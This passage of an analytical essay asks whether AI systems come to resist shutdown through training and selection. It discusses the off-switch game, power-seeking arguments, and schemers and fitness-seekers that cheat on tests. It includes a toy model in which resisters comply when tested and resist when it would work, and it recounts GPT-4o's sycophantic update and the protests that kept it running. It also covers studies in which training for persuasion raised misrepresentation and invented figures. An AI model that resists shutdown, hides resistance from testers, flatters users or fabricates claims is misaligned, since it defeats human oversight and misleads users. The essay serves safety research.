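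*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses a model to show that even a goal-directed robot can have reason to keep its off switch working, if it wants whatever a person wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it disables the switch and acts, the expected value is 2. If it lets the person decide, and the person judges correctly nine times in ten, the expected value rises to 5, because the person will usually stop a bad action. A robot certain that the action is worth 10 would expect 10 from acting and only 9 from letting the person decide. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

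In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad makes Boudry's distinction more exact by separating the claim that something would help to achieve many goals (*Goal Realization*) from the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue it (*Goal Pursuit*). Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He adds that a catastrophe would require agents to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and the claim that they would do so is much stronger than *Goal Pursuit*.

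Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Its answer was that it would not give people tumours to speed up the research. This is a reason to doubt that a language model will treat the goal in its instructions as the only thing that matters. But a model imitating decent people would give the same answer, and a model's account of what it would do is weaker evidence than its behaviour.

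Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, and proves that on some definitions an agent with randomly chosen preferences is more likely to choose the more powerful position. He also proves that power cannot rank every pair of options. For example, an agent might have two options for influencing which of four outcomes occurs. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first option, which avoids that outcome with certainty rather than with probability 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which produces that outcome with probability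 1/2 rather than 1/3.

Resisting shutdown can be a mixed choice of this kind, because the system keeps the options that come with running but may lose its operator's trust and every job that depends on that trust. The theory may predict little in a world where many others can push back, but Tarsney expects it to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, for whom such losses matter less.

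The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo rejects the idea that self-preservation could be a subgoal. He told Quanta Magazine that a system would care about survival only if it had to keep itself in existence, as a living cell does by taking in nutrients and maintaining its membrane. A language model's output has no effect on whether the model stays intact. He may be right about caring, but the coffee robot disables its off switch so that it can fetch the coffee, and its operator would have the same problem whether or not the robot cared about survival.

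### Several motives that fit the same training

If motives don't come from intelligence alone, an AI system most likely gets them from training. In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a *behavioral selection model* of how this happens. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, restates it in terms of cognitive patterns, meaning whatever inside an AI drives its choices. During training, a pattern leads to actions, the actions have consequences such as reward, and the consequences affect which patterns training strengthens. The model predicts that the patterns with the most influence after release will be those whose actions during training did the most to get them selected.

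At least three kinds of pattern can do this equally well. *Fitness-seekers* pursue influence after release for its own sake, or something closely tied to it, such as reward. *Schemers* pursue influence as a means to some other long-term aim. *Kludges* pursue a mixture of things that happened to correlate with selection in training, such as passing tests or pleasing the user.

All three patterns would lead a model to cheat on a badly written programming test and earn the same reward. Training based only on the reward can't distinguish them, and a developer who sees the cheating can't tell which motive caused it.

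After release, the motives could lead to different responses to a shutdown order. A fitness-seeker that wants a high score on its present task might resist until it received the score. A schemer might comply for as long as it expected resistance to fail. A kludge would do whatever its collection of habits produced, which might be nothing unusual. Thorstad describes a simple case of something like a kludge. An agent was trained to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. A model rewarded for finishing long tasks could similarly come to value continuing to run, but only if it was interrupted during training and earned more reward by evading the interruptions.

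Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and involves no unnecessary reasoning about means. This argument counts a little against schemers, which must first work out that doing well in training will help them later. It applies less to kludges, which may require hardly any reasoning.

This process differs from selection among released systems, and it is only loosely a case of cumulative selection, since training adjusts a network in a calculated direction. The competing patterns are inside one network, and the developer's reward determines which ones are strengthened before any customer sees the result. A company's first model could acquire a motive in this way, even if no other model had been withdrawn. Among released systems, whole models compete for users and successors, and price or reputation can matter as much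 as behaviour. The two processes can also favour opposite behaviour. A reward for finishing tasks might strengthen a habit of ignoring interruptions, and customers might then abandon the model because it will not stop.

According to the follow-up post, the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's reflection could change its motives, which might be the largest influence on them. The post also predicts that motives will change after release as AI systems gain better memory and communicate with one another. Similarly, much of what people want comes from their culture and not from selection on their ancestors.

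### Two systems in two settings

Selection among systems can make resistance to shutdown more or less common, whatever first caused it. Suppose that 1,000 AI systems do the same work equally well, and that half resist shutdown and half accept it. Each year the operators order 30 per cent of each kind to shut down, for ordinary reasons such as cost. The accepting systems all comply, but the resisting ones evade half of their orders, so only 15 per cent of them are shut down. The operators then copy the survivors, without favouring either kind, until there are 1,000 again. The copies behave like the originals.

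In one setting, the operators can also detect resistance, and each year they find and remove half of the resisters that are still running. In the other setting, they cannot detect it. Each year, 70 per cent of the accepting systems survive in both settings. Of the resisting systems, 85 per cent survive each year where operators cannot detect resistance, and 42.5 per cent where they can.

| Year | Share that resist, if operators detect and remove resisters | Share that resist, if operators cannot |
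|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 38% | 55% |
| 5 | 8% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 87% |

The same two kinds of system appear in both settings, but selection favours acceptance in one and resistance in the other. With these numbers, selection favours acceptance once operators catch more than about 18 per cent of the remaining resisters each year. Whether selection favours self-preservation therefore depends on the operators as well as the systems.

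Suppose a few resisters comply whenever they are tested and resist only when resistance will work, so operators catch just 5 per cent of them a year. About 81 per cent of these resisters would survive each year, compared with 70 per cent of the accepting systems. They would slowly spread in the same setting that eliminates open resisters.

Changing the conditions would also help to distinguish selection from reasoning. If the operators stopped looking for resisters after five years, selection would take about another 13 years to raise the resisters' share of the systems from 8 per cent back to half. A system that had accepted shutdown only because it expected resistance to fail could change its behaviour as soon as it learned that the operators had stopped looking.

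## What has been observed in AI models that are kept, changed or retired

Suppose that chatbots become friendlier over five years. Selection is one possible explanation, but a developer might also have decided, for reasons of its own, to make each new model friendlier than the last. Evidence that selection was responsible would have to show three things:

- Variation: some models or versions were friendlier than others.
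- Causal effect: friendliness itself led people to keep or copy those models, and not something that came with it, such as a low price or a place at the top of a menu.
- Transmission: later models were friendly because earlier ones had been.

The family trees on Hugging Face and the experiments with owl-loving models are mainly about how traits pass from one model to another, since neither measured whether a trait affected how often people copied a model. That effect is harder to establish, and the best way is to give people different versions at random and see which they prefer. Companies routinely do this before they release an update.

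### An update that users preferred

OpenAI released its model GPT-4o in May 2024 and changed it several times under the same name. For an update in April 2025, engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report syndicated in Khaleej Times. The company then gave different versions to different users in an A/B test. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

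OpenAI finished releasing the update to everyone on Friday 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Developers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, it weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. None of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

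The candidates varied, and the A/B test is good evidence that something about HH made people prefer it. It is weaker evidence that flattery was the reason, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. If flattery was the cause, it first helped HH reach all of ChatGPT's users and then, within a week, led OpenAI to withdraw it. In Harris's model, deception likewise spreads only while it raises fitness.

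The withdrawn version's sycophancy was mostly not passed on, because OpenAI went back to an earlier version and said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. But the earlier version was not necessarily free of flattery, and people at the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. If a developer withdraws only the models that flatter conspicuously, the models that follow can still flatter as much as people will tolerate.

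### Six more months in service

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, with no transition period (Willison, 2025). After users protested, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August all paying users could choose it again. Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them, even though he thought GPT-5 performed better in most ways (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*).

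GPT-4o finally left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts 641 days from its release to its retirement, including 451 as the default model. The other 190 days, 30 per cent of the total, came after it was first removed, and it would have been absent for nearly all of them if nobody had protested.

The protest therefore kept the model in service longer, but it is less certain which trait caused the protest. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) found a similar mixture of reasons in 1,482 social media posts. People objected both because they relied on the model at work and because they were emotionally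 attached to it.

Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, published on X between August 2025 and March 2026. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined, assigning up to two reasons to each post. Of the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent alternative. Only 11 per cent mentioned personalised help or a shared history of working together.

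These figures come from a campaign and don't represent GPT-4o's users in general. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each, and people who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag.

Habit could also explain GPT-4o's return, since removing any model that had been the default for 15 months would have disrupted many people's routines. There was no equally familiar model with a cold manner to compare it with. OpenAI removed several other models at the same time, and Altman at first promised to restore only GPT-4o, but none of the others had been the default during those 15 months. GPT-4o's warmth probably helped bring it back, but it is unclear from this history how much.

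To measure which traits generally keep models in service, researchers would have to compare many models, including those whose removal nobody protested. Wu's study is closely related, but it covers only people's reasons for wanting to keep one model. It does not test whether models with the qualities those people valued last longer than others.

### Why GPT-4o was retired

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January 2026, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. A Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished said it could be hundreds of thousands.

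The figure of 0.1 per cent of all users understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could use it. By then only users who paid at least $20 a month had access, and they had to select it from a sub-menu for every new chat. If one user in 20 paid that much, for example, that 0.1 per cent would be 2 per cent of those with access. OpenAI had said it would judge the model by its usage, but usage depended partly on where OpenAI put it in the menu.

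According to the Journal's report, officials said in internal meetings that they were also withdrawing GPT-4o because they found it difficult to contain its potential for harm. The Decoder adds that the company credited the model with large increases in ChatGPT's daily users, but that doctors had linked it to psychotic delusions. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*), but this time the company went ahead with the withdrawal.

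GPT-4o's users campaigned to keep it in service, while the model itself did nothing to stay. If its manner encouraged unhealthy attachment, the same manner that kept it in service for six more months also contributed to its retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its withdrawal. Premise 5 (that selection favours self-preservation at human expense) could be true in this way without any model resisting shutdown, but GPT-4o was protected only until the developer judged the drawbacks too great.

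### What the successors inherited

OpenAI designed GPT-5 partly to correct problems with GPT-4o. Wu notes that the company listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among the new model's improvements. OpenAI then moved partway back toward GPT-4o. According to its retirement notice, feedback about GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities, and ChatGPT gained controls for warmth and enthusiasm. According to OpenAI's release notes, GPT-5.3 Instant also reflects user feedback on tone. Fortune reports that some users found GPT-5.2 cold compared with GPT-4o.

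Keeman and Keeman measured some of the differences by running 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, five times each, with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A language model scored the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10 on scales that drew on clinical psychology.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
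| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in the other two measures were not. The models differed most in a conversation with a child who disclosed self-harm. GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. Taken at face value, these scores indicate that the newer models kept GPT-4o's empathy but not its tendency to miss danger.

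The empathy result is weaker than it looks. Every model scored close to 9 out of 10, so the scale may be too coarse to detect a difference that users would notice. GPT-5-mini is also the smallest model of its generation, and most protesters were comparing GPT-4o with a different model. Keeman and Keeman conclude, without having asked any users, that users mistook a change in how the models handled danger for a loss of empathy.

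GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 seem to have got their warmth at least partly through complaints that OpenAI read and acted on. This is a loose form of transmission, like the one in Charbonneau's thought experiment, where a machine makes each batch of bacteria from records of the last. Complaints can pass on only traits that people notice and the developer accepts. A hidden trait, such as a preference for owls, would have to pass through weights or training data.

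GPT-4o's history also shows why length of service is a poor measure of fitness. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT after 641 days, on the same day as the standard versions of GPT-5, which had replaced it as the default in August and had been there for only 190 days. But OpenAI continued the newer line with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3, so GPT-5 may well have contributed more to later models.

### Models trained to win an audience

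Experimenters, unlike OpenAI's customers, can control transmission. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write for competitive settings. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. El and Zou told the models to stay faithful to the source.

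The training had four steps:

1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article.
2. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, each of whom gave an opinion of the messages and chose one.
3. El and Zou discarded the message that lost the vote and fine-tuned the model on the winner.
4. In one version of the method, they also trained the model to predict the characters' opinions.

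They then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new examples per task. GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harmful content. The table gives results for training that included the characters' opinions.

| Task and model | Contests won against the original | Harmful content checked for | Share of messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% → 1.3% |
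| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Figures not in the source | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Figures not in the source | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Figures not in the source | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Figures not in the source | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou classify invented figures as disinformation. In one case, the trained model said that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. They also counted populist phrases such as "take back" in campaign statements. The rate rose from 27 to 30 per cent with Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent with Llama. Whether that counts as harm is debatable, since human politicians often use such phrases.

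The percentages in the abstract are relative increases, so they look larger than the absolute changes. The largest, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's posts. The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing is about three extra pitches in a thousand. Repeated checks of the untrained model varied by more than that, flagging between 1.8 and 2.5 per cent of its pitches.

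This experiment has variation and transmission built in, because the model writes different messages and then learns from the ones that win. It is less clear whether false claims help a message win. After training, Qwen misrepresented products more often but won hardly any extra sales, while Llama became more successful on social media and invented fewer figures. A more direct test could give the audience pairs of messages that differ only in whether they contain a false claim, and count how often the false one wins.

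The type of audience also affected the results. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of characters defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more often. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent. Invented figures in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts on social media fell by about 6 per cent.

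In one test, human participants chose the trained Llama model's product description over the original model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent. This supports the claim that the training made the model more persuasive, but the reported significance overstates the strength of this evidence because the calculation treats each choice as independent, although 38 people made about 24 choices each. The test also did not examine whether false claims persuaded them.

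A real market would differ in ways that could reduce the harm. The simulated customers made one choice and never received the product, so they could not return it, leave a bad review or sue. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know more than the message tells them and penalise made-up claims. Companies can also block training for some purposes. When El and Zou tried the same training on GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's system rejected the election data but allowed the sales and social media data.

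### Learning from answers that users keep

El and Zou trained each model in a single round, but cumulative selection requires more than one. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied five rounds in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*. People publish some of a chatbot's answers, often the ones that worked, and developers later train the next model on text collected from the web. Corrêa and colleagues say that GPT-3.5's web training data included GPT-3's outputs, and that GPT-4 was also trained on its predecessors' outputs.

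The researchers simulated this with a small model, Qwen3 4B, and three kinds of planning puzzle. In Blocksworld the model rearranges stacks of blocks, in Rovers it plans the work of robots on Mars, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes around a grid without trapping them in corners. A program checked the answers to 1,000 puzzles of each kind and discarded the wrong ones. If several generations of the model had solved the same puzzle, the program kept the shortest solution. They then fine-tuned the model on the remaining answers, including those from earlier generations, and repeated the process.

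After five generations, the model solved about three times as many puzzles as the original in Blocksworld and Sokoban, and five times as many in Rovers. Most of the improvement came in the first three generations. The original model's Blocksworld solutions mostly had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35, so it had learned more than how to format its answers. The researchers tested the model on the same puzzles that had supplied its training answers, though no one had given it any solutions.

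Corrêa and colleagues also proved that this process is a form of reinforcement learning, even though nobody writes down a reward. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to puzzle x, and let the reward R be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. REINFORCE, a standard method of reinforcement learning, changes the weights in the direction of the average of

R ∇ log π(y|x)

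Wrong answers contribute nothing, because their reward, R, is 0. If three answers out of ten are correct, REINFORCE adds up their gradients and divides by ten. Fine-tuning on the correct answers divides the same sum by three, so it takes a larger step in the same direction. Answers from earlier generations need an extra weight, because the current model would give them with a different probability.

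Corrêa and colleagues base their main safety concern on this proof. When users choose what to publish, their choices act as a reward that no developer has seen or approved and that could conflict with safety training. For example, if people mostly published answers in which a chatbot ignored its restrictions, the next version might learn to do the same. The researchers argue that this could happen but did not test it.

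Their experiment passes all three tests, but only for answers. Answers vary, the program keeps some because they are correct, and fine-tuning transmits what made them correct. Each generation of the model, however, has exactly one successor whatever its traits, so the selection term for models in the Price equation is zero and all the improvement appears in the transmission term. A line of models can change considerably through selection among answers even if no model lasts longer or has more successors than another.

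The simulation's program always identified the correct answers, whereas people on the web also share answers because they are funny, flattering or outrageous. A developer's training data mixes these shared answers with human writing and the outputs of rival models, and the developer applies its own filters. The mechanism could still help a retired model influence later ones. The #Keep4o Community's campaign page, *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026), claims more than a million posts. If many of those posts quote GPT-4o's warmest replies, a later model could learn some of GPT-4o's manner from them.

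### Retired models that can come back

Companies can retire a model without destroying it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could make them available again. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and to keep a report with the weights. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

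Storing a model costs far less than running it. The weights of a model with a trillion learned numbers, at two bytes each, would fit on a two-terabyte disk, while serving that model to the public occupies expensive computers all day. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic as saying that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that the company retires models to make room for new ones. If a company retires every model on much the same schedule, how long a model stays in service depends on when its replacement is ready and very little on the model's own traits.

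A stored model is also more like a seed in a seed bank than an extinct species. A developer can return it to service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o within days in August 2025, or build a new version from it years later, whereas an extinct species can have no more descendants.

Bringing back even a few retired systems each year can stop filtering by survival from eliminating the fragile ones. In the earlier example of 500 fragile and 500 durable systems, which operators shut down at yearly rates of 50 and 10 per cent, the durable share rose towards 100 per cent. If operators instead stored every system they shut down and brought back 5 per cent of the stored systems of each kind every year, both kinds would remain in service. The proportion of each kind running settles at r/(r + d), where d is the fraction of running systems withdrawn each year and r is the fraction of stored systems restored.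 In the long run, about 45 fragile and 167 durable systems would be running, a durable share of 79 per cent.

That example assumes that companies bring back one in 20 retired models each year, but the real share may be far lower. A model in storage has no users and no direct influence, even if its weights are safe. Anthropic hopes to make its past models available to the public again at some point, but it has promised only to preserve them for as long as the company exists.

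Retirement can also be partial. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that GPT-4o remained available to developers through the company's API, which lets other programs use its models. But Wu reports that OpenAI removed the API's continually updated ChatGPT version on 17 February 2026, and that the latest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. Developers could still use a model called GPT-4o, but not the later version that many of the protesters had been talking to.

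Reversible withdrawal could also give a goal-directed system less reason to resist shutdown, because the system might resume its work later. This depends on whether the work can wait. A system trying to prove a theorem might lose little from a year in storage, but one that had to convert a client's files by Friday would lose as much as it would from deletion.
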